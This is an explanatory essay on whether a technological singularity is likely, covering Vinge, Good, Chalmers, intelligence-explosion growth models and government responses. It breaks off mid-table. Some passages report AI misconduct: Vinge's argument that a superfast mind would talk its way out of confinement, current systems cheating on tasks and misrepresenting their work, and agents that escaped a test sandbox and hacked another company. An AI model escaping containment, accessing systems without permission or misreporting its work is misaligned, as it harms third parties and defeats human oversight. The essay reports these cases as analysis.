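# Is a technological singularity likely, and would government awareness change that?

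## What did Vinge claim, and what is a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that earlier models of the future stop working. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the phrase this meaning. His first printed piece on it was an opinion column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He set out the idea more fully ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

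In the same paper, Vinge predicted that if the singularity can happen, it will, and that progress toward it would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. This political prediction depends on how states and companies behave when they are afraid, while his forecast about machines depends on what technology can do, so a reader can accept either without the other.

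### Earlier versions of the idea

The word "singularity" predates Vinge's use of it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology. The pace of change gave the impression that humanity was nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, so the phrase may be Ulam's and not von Neumann's. The surrounding text does not discuss intelligent machines, and the preceding sentence is about whether humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

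The part of Vinge's claim about machines comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

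Part of Good's argument is true by definition, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't determine how large the next improvement will be or how long it will take to find. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress could be very slow. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't establish that without some estimate of how the gains compare with the growing difficulty.

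Three years earlier, Good (1962) had described the route more simply in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a little more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then undergo an "explosive" development, far faster than ever before. He guessed 1978 as the date. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not.

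Good imagined a machine doing all the design work, but in practice people and AI systems can share it, and newer terms reflect this. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems, however much people help. *AI research automation* is the share of AI development work, such as writing code or running experiments, that AI systems do themselves. At 100 percent, Good's loop runs without people. The work also requires *compute*, the computing hardware and operations that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Even a very capable machine designer must wait if it lacks the compute to try out its designs. An *intelligence explosion* now means an AI-driven acceleration strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less.

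### What Vinge added

Vinge listed four routes past human intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

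Vinge thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a mind from scratch, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. Even so, building an AI fits Good's loop most directly, because an AI system that can do AI research is also what that research improves.

Vinge expected rapid change because of an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speed would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. The analogy makes a large change believable, but it doesn't establish how fast it would happen. Much research has to wait for a chemical reaction or a clinical trial, and faster thinking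 would not shorten either.

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that only runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never add up to one human insight. He expected forecasts to fail because strong superhumanity would make later events as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm" (Vinge, 2007, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*).

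The word "singularity" has misled people because it sounds mathematical. In mathematics, a singularity can be a finite date at which a growth equation goes to infinity. Some models of economic or technological growth have such a date, but it is a feature of the model. Vinge explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that he had borrowed the word for a place where some regularity breaks down and the rules change, and that nothing need become infinite there.

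This leaves the concept loose, as the economist Robin Hanson complained in an email discussion among futurists (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge had reduced his claim to two points, that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues and that progress after it would be harder to understand than past advances. Hanson replied that this amounted to saying big changes will come when we get superhumans. He added that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed were not part of the concept and that Vinge would not defend them. The complaint is fair, because no measurement could identify the moment when "earlier models stop working". Evidence has to come from what would cause that moment, namely the abilities of machines and the pace at which they improve.

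### The argument that nobody can prevent it

The case for inevitability takes up a single paragraph of the 1993 paper. With its background assumptions filled in, it runs as follows.

1. Technology can produce intelligence greater than human.
2. Such intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence.
3. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
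4. So a law or custom that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first.

The conclusion is that if the singularity is possible it will occur, and government fear will not prevent it. Call this *Vinge's inevitability claim*.

Vinge claimed that a singularity is possible and that fear of it would not prevent it. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. If machines can never match human ability, there would be no singularity, even if competition were as fierce as Vinge said and every ban were evaded. If superhuman machines are feasible but the few states able to build them agree not to, and keep the agreement, then Vinge was right that the technology is possible but wrong that governments would fail to stop it.

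The argument's greatest strength is that it doesn't require anyone to want a singularity. Every advance brings an advantage, so a company that automates its accounts and an army that automates its logistics each move toward a singularity for ordinary reasons, and stopping doesn't seem worth the loss at any single step. Even a government that dreaded a singularity could find each next advance attractive.

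The weak point is the phrase "someone else". A ban in one country leaves the prize to others, but if every country that could win it had a ban, nobody would get it unless someone cheated. Vinge begins with all the world's governments in fear, then reasons about laws as though some capable rival would always stay outside them. Premise 3 alone doesn't establish whether frightened rivals can hold each other back, which depends on how races and agreements work. Vinge also offers no historical evidence here. The one prohibition he mentions, on machines "in the form of the mind of man", comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

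Vinge used the same competitive premise against safety measures. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed controlling superhuman machines through physical confinement or built-in rules. Vinge answered that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous model. If he overrated competition, his objection to rules and his case against bans are both weaker.

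### Two concessions

Vinge did not think a singularity was certain. He cited the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued against the practicality of machine minds. He also described a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where participants disagreed about the brain's computing power. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain.

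Vinge wrote that if the pessimists were right, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. When he ranked the outcomes for Finney and colleagues in 1998, he put "no Singularity" second, behind a very rapid transition through networks of small devices. In 2005 he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic future. He explained how it might fail with a half-joking law that the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Under that law, each thousandfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount to the most software can achieve, so exponential progress in chips would produce steady rather than runaway progress in software.

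Vinge also conceded that people can influence how the singularity happens. He argued that they cannot prevent it, but added that "we are the initiators". Small things trigger even the largest avalanche, he wrote, and people are free to set the initial conditions so that events unfold in less hostile ways than they otherwise might. He admitted that the right nudge may not be obvious. Still, this is a large exception to his claim of inevitability, and it means that government awareness could matter a great deal even if it never prevents the singularity.

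### Whether, when and in what form

Arguments about the singularity often become confused because some people are discussing whether it will happen, others when, and others what it will be like.

The inevitability claim has no deadline, so a government that delayed a singularity by fifty years would not have refuted it, even if the delay did a lot of good.

Vinge made a separate prediction about timing, saying he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the science writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware, but he later warned a computing audience against this method in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, saying, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated." In late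 2026, his window has about four years left, while Good's date of 1978 is long past. A missed date counts against the forecaster's method but doesn't make a singularity any less possible, though a long run of misses is a reason to trust the next date less.

The form of a singularity includes its route, its speed, and who has control while it happens. Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, a transition that lasts years and whose beginning and end people might still dispute, with a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one. He listed "the chaotic climax of a military arms race" as one way a hard takeoff might happen. Official fear could therefore do harm as well as good, because governments that fear one another more than the machines might rush into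 a hard takeoff.

### Four levels of government response

A government can respond to the danger at four levels, though Vinge wrote of fear as if it were a single condition. It *recognises* the danger when it accepts that machines may surpass people and that the result could be disastrous. It *fears* the danger when that prospect affects its decisions. It *restricts at home* when it slows or stops development within its borders, and *restricts jointly* when it does so with its rivals under terms that bind them too. None of these guarantees the next. A ministry may recognise the risk but see mainly a commercial opening, and a very frightened state may speed up development to build the first such machine itself.

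In his famous sentence, Vinge imagines governments that recognise the danger and fear it. His remark about laws and customs extends the argument to domestic restrictions. He did not discuss joint restrictions in 1993, and his argument would cover them only with another premise, either that rivals cannot reach an agreement or that one of them would break it undetected. He came close to supplying such a premise in 2005, when he called bans on forms of research futile and said nobody could ban secret military work on amplifying human intelligence.

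Good had been more willing to imagine joint control. He wrote in 1962 that it was desirable to have, sooner or later, only one of these machines, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he wrote, the machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one.

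## Can machines become more intelligent than people?

Good and Vinge both expected machines to surpass people, but neither argued for it one premise at a time. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, did so, using three levels of machine ability. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

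1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers allowed more time than Vinge. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each step of his argument also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers's conclusion is weaker than Vinge's claim of inevitability because it leaves open whether people will stop.

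### The case for each premise

Chalmers gives two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. He admits evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. Both arguments are stronger evidence that human-level AI is possible than of when it will arrive.

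The step to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. A perfect brain simulation would also be only as intelligent as the original, although fast copies might help find another method. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010. Chalmers thought then that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms, and said human-level AI before about 2040 would surprise him.

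The last premise, Good's loop, works only if greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations yield more than a hundredfold gain. But if each gain is half the previous one (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the total never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

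### The obstacles Chalmers admits

Chalmers sorts the possible failures into three classes:

- *Structural obstacles* would break the loop itself. Intelligence might have a ceiling close to the human level, people might be just unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might shrink as in the example above.
- *Correlation obstacles* would make the loop uninteresting. Machines might become ever better at programming without becoming better at science or diplomacy.
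- *Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters. They include disasters and shortages of resources, but also a lack of desire to build such machines and active efforts to prevent them.

He thinks it unlikely that evolution stopped near the upper limit of intelligence. He takes the objection about diminishing returns more seriously, but answers that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is Turing, who helped to give the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. One famous success, chosen after the fact, is weak support for a general law.

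Chalmers considers human or machine motives the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen. He discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Vinge reasoned the same way, and the military would have to act on that reasoning, but a discussion at one academy is poor evidence of what a frightened government would do. Prinz (2013) thought a more serious obstacle was that human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity.

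### Penrose and Searle

Penrose, one of the two critics of machine minds whom Vinge cited, based his argument on Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argued that human mathematicians can see that certain of these statements are true, so their understanding cannot consist of following such rules, and no computer program can reproduce it. He suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replied that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. AI would therefore remain possible in principle even if Penrose were right, but it could take a very long time because nobody knows how to build such a system.

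Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, even if the computer behaves exactly like a person. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and producing fluent Chinese answers by following a rulebook, without understanding any of the conversation. Chalmers disagrees, but he points out that the singularity argument doesn't depend on who is right, because intelligence can be defined entirely by what a system does. If a program designs a better computer chip, that chip will speed up the next program whether or not the first one understands or feels anything.

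### How much hardware a mind needs

At the 1992 workshop that Vinge described, estimates of how far computers fell short of the brain ran from a factor of a thousand to a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubled in power every two years, it would close the smaller gap by about 2012 and the larger one by about 2058. The majority followed the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that computers would match the brain between 2002 and 2032. The pessimists relied on research suggesting that structures inside each neuron also compute.

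Nobody has settled how much computing a brain does, but the answer matters less than it did. Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-equivalent machines before hardware matched the brain, and he expected success to need considerably more power than that. Machines have since beaten people at some very hard intellectual work. If the higher estimates of how much computing neurons do are right, AI systems do this work with far less computing power than a brain has. The answer still matters for brain simulation, which has to reproduce what the neurons do.

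### The signs that no singularity is coming

In the mid-2000s, the clock speeds of individual processors stopped rising quickly, which resembled the levelling-off in hardware that Vinge had described in 1993. But the main cause was heat, not a failure to automate design work, and manufacturers kept increasing total performance by running many processors in parallel.

In his 2007 talk, Vinge described a longer decline, the "Age of Failed Dreams", which would begin when people failed to work out the software. Programming would remain a matter of software engineering. Projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware would fail more and more spectacularly, customers would lose interest in better chips, and manufacturers would slow down. Research on materials would then stagnate for lack of new computers. People would have vast databases but no software that could use them properly.

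The sign about programming held for about eighteen years and then failed quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the AI-written share of approved code at the AI company Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Demand for hardware has risen, whereas in Vinge's scenario it collapses. The same paper reports that leading AI companies are investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The later steps in the scenario, in which chipmakers slow down and materials research suffers, depend on a collapse in demand. The databases haven't gone unused either, because developers have trained AI models on much of the text on the internet.

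Spectacular failures have continued, but they don't fit Vinge's pattern well. Britain began dismantling a national health-records programme in 2011 after spending billions of pounds, but training AI models, the largest effort to exploit growing hardware power, has produced able models. Vinge also predicted disasters in fully automated systems. Chan and colleagues describe one involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. This happened because the operators lost control of very able software, whereas Vinge expected disasters from software too poor to do its job.

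Another sign Vinge gave in 2005, "software bloat with less and less payoff", is too vague to score. Overall, the record counts against the failure he imagined, in which nobody learns to write software that makes good use of the hardware. AI progress could still stall for other reasons, including the shrinking gains that worried Chalmers.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The best-known recent result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026, after finding it with the company's AI model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, according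 to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's core checker in several languages, which helps catch errors in the checker itself because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

The speed surprised the experts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Claude did have help from Levent Alpöge. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he guided the work from a simplified version of the problem to the right full-scale setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

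In August, an unreleased version of Claude had failed at the same problem when an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked it to try. Anthropic reported that Claude tried 650 ideas without success, then directed about 60 AI helpers for a day and a half and improved a related bound instead. Going from that to a full proof in three months is remarkable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the model's progress, because an expert number theorist guided the later attempt.

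On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly computers can solve a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that the running time of any method must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). As *n* grows, that exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, so the hypothesis is false.

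The divisor √log *n* grows extremely slowly, however, so the result matters more to theory than to everyday computing. In an interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, said he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. He also said he would have much preferred a human to find the refutation and explain the thinking behind it.

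Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks, including software work, that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. AI systems have also found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety, without human help. Yet they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, given hours or days. Systems with high benchmark scores also don't always make people more productive.

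### Superiority at some things

These abilities don't fit Chalmers's three levels. AI systems passed the best people at some tasks before they matched competent people at others, so it is unclear whether they have reached human level. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers does define them in the published paper, but only by comparing amounts of "intelligence", which he assumes can be measured on one scale.

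Chalmers concedes that intelligence may not be a single quantity, and he restates the argument without assuming that it is. Suppose people can build machines that have more of some ability, such as programming, than they do, and that having more of it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build machines with more still. That ability will then explode unless something prevents it, and so will any other ability that reliably rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. Whether a given ability does rise with programming is an empirical question, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for science than for happiness.

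In this version, machines could start an intelligence explosion while remaining worse than people at many things. A system that surpassed people at AI research might still struggle to plan a wedding, an example from Understanding AI. The things AI cannot do therefore count against a singularity only if AI research depends on them. But brilliance at mathematics could start the loop only if it carried over to AI research. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, expects it to, because the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything developers can definitively test, including improvements to AI. The weak point is that developers may not be able to test much of AI research this way. For example, they can use Lean to check a proof, but not to choose which idea should get a laboratory's next three months of computing time.

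Being better than people at digital work may also give machines less power over the physical world than one might expect. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated programs that search for improvements by testing hypotheses. A program that always chose the best available hypothesis took 9.4 units of time to find every improvement when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. The simulation illustrates how slow tests could limit even this program, but it does not show that the limit is real, because Luuk assumed that intelligence cannot shorten a test. Good scientists do sometimes find a faster experiment. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital fields, which include most AI research.

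Uneven progress could also give people some warning. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before they become superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

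## How would AI improving AI produce an explosion?

Good's loop leads to an explosion only if the gains from each improvement outpace the growing difficulty of finding the next. Economists have an equation that compares the two for human inventors, and researchers now apply it to AI. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- *A* is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by efficiency: if developers get the same ability from half the compute, *A* has doubled.
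- *dA/dt* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *E* is effective research labour, the total amount of research that people and AI systems are doing.
- λ (lambda) measures the gain from adding researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At lower values some of the extra effort goes to waste, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed workforce improves software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, each doubling takes that workforce twice as long as the last.

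*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady. Companies can't double their human research staff every few months. But if AI systems do all the research and become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. If improvements instead make the systems more able without reducing the computing power they need, Chan and colleagues get the same relation only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to ability, which they admit is questionable.

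The AI research workforce could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. They assume that systems as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

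Putting *E* = *kA* into the equation, where *k* is a constant, gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is another constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, the growth rate stays the same. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and progress fades. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

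Cunningham and colleagues express the same threshold as an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when software quality rises by 1 percent. Better software affects that speed by making the next idea harder or easier to find and by supplying more AI labour. Progress accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1, but even full automation of research doesn't guarantee that they will.

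### A worked example

Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double the efficiency of AI training.

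The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. The ninth takes about 16 days, and all nine take about 17 months. Software is then 512 times better than at the start and improving slightly more than ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Each doubling takes 0.763 times as long as the one before, so the later doublings add very little time, and even infinitely many would take only 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months, in total. The end of those 19 months is the model's mathematical singularity, and in the two months before it, *A* grows past every finite level.

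With a lower λ, progress may not accelerate. If λ equals β, every doubling takes 4.5 months and nine take about 40 months. If λ is 0.81 and β stays at 1.01, *r* is about 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, even though AI systems are doing all the work. Nine doublings then take more than six years, and the tenth takes almost 16 months.

The example's λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. The ratio of λ to β, *r*, determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, *r* is still 1.39, but the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months and the singularity after about 26.

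However, the example assumes that the first doubling happens at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump in speed when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes that jump. It estimates that software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast once AI fully automated AI research, with a median of 8. Progress would then speed up further or slow down, depending on *r*.

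### Before automation is complete

The example assumes that people no longer take part in the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before that, when AI systems can do only some research tasks. During this period, better software helps in two ways. *Efficiency* gains let AI do more work with the same compute on tasks it can already do, while *capability* gains let it do new tasks.

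Efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by the tasks that only people can do. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises total research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90 percent of them, the limit is about 370-fold. Both figures depend on Tadepalli's value for how far extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. Capability gains alone also fail to produce an explosion, because they spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

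An explosion therefore needs both kinds of gain to be fast enough, because more of one cannot make up for too little of the other. But it can happen without complete automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, and progress can still accelerate without limit if that share shrinks fast enough.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, any acceleration that lasts ends in a mathematical singularity. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is a result of the equation's particular form. He considers another equation:

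dA/dt = A · log A

Here the growth rate is log *A*, so each doubling of *A* raises it by the same amount, whereas in the worked example each doubling raised it by the same percentage. The second doubling takes roughly 1/2 as long as the first, the third 1/3 as long, the fourth 1/4 as long, and so on. The sum of these times grows without limit, so *A* is still finite on every date, even though it outgrows every exponential curve.

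Growth like this could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose, because they could learn from one another. Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could easily push growth out of that range. Alone, this result would be a mathematical curiosity, but he then shows that the same kind of growth becomes normal once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

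Ord defines *r* as the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas Chan and colleagues define it as λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so they give the same threshold. In the worked example both come to about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, Ord's *r* would be 1.5 and Chan and colleagues' *r* would be 2.

### Generation time

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a developer has to design, train and deploy a system before it can work on its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*.

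If every round of improvement takes three months, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* can't become infinite by then, however large the gains. An equation that would produce a singularity in continuous time instead produces faster-than-exponential growth without one.

A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over improving them. After the first two-year doubling, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take only four years in total.

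Ord proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for a singularity. The generation times must have a finite total, and *A* must grow without any upper bound. He gives two examples to show how much depends on the first condition:

- In one, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, an absurdly large gain. There is no singularity, because the times have no finite total.
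- In the other, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 units and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. Infinitely many rounds now fit into about 100 units of time, and *A* becomes infinite by then.

Falling doubling times are easy to mistake for falling time between models. In the worked example, the ninth doubling takes 16 days, although training a leading model can take three months or more. Both can be true because one new model could be several doublings better than the last. But if each model still took three months, the gains would arrive in ever-larger jumps and there would be no singularity. Ord describes another warning sign that is easy to misread, in which the growth rate is 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If that pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach infinity.

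Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion with a different model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They assume that each improvement starts helping with research only after a fixed delay, and prove that any delay, however short, removes the singularity. But with a three-month delay and the *r* of the worked example, the total number of doublings still doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run, so removing the singularity does very little to make the growth manageable.

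Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops can already run in seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around itself. But those tools are a small part of what makes a system good at research, so the gains would soon run out unless the underlying model also improved. This argument is plausible, but it is a judgement about engineering, not part of Ord's proof.

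### Software, chips and factories

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed amount of compute, but AI could also help produce more of it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and data used in their successors. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories and the mining and transport that supply them.

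| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making enough chips: many months | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | About 80% | About a hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

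Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call these numbers very rough, and their odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation. They expect the software loop to come first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have detailed data about how they do it. Chip production will probably be automated last because that requires advanced robots.

The slowest loop is also the most likely to accelerate. New software ideas get harder to find, but twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as there are enough raw materials. If the robots also improve their own design, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. An explosion could therefore still happen even if the software loop fades. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find fairly plausible, the first two loops are too weak to accelerate, but the third does. AI progress from the third loop starts at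 about its 2020 to 2024 pace and becomes extremely fast much later.

The route also affects who could see an explosion coming. A software explosion could happen on existing computers, perhaps inside a single American company. An explosion that relied on chip production would need mines, power stations and factories in many countries, so it would be very hard to keep secret.

The loops can strengthen one another, and higher economic output can fund more research in all of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links together. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a mathematical singularity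 within six years. An estimate of *r* for software alone may therefore understate the feedback in the whole economy.

### How uncertain the date is

The worked example gives a single date because progress in it is smooth. Real ideas arrive irregularly, so Li and colleagues add chance to the same equation. In their model, each new idea arrives after a random wait and multiplies software quality by a fixed factor. Better software shortens the average wait for the next idea. They prove that, even with this randomness, an explosion is still certain if *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise. But the date becomes uncertain, and how uncertain depends on whether progress consists of many small ideas or a few big ones.

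| Gain from each idea | Average date of the singularity | Range covering 90% of cases | Average time until an ideal observer detects acceleration | Average time left after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
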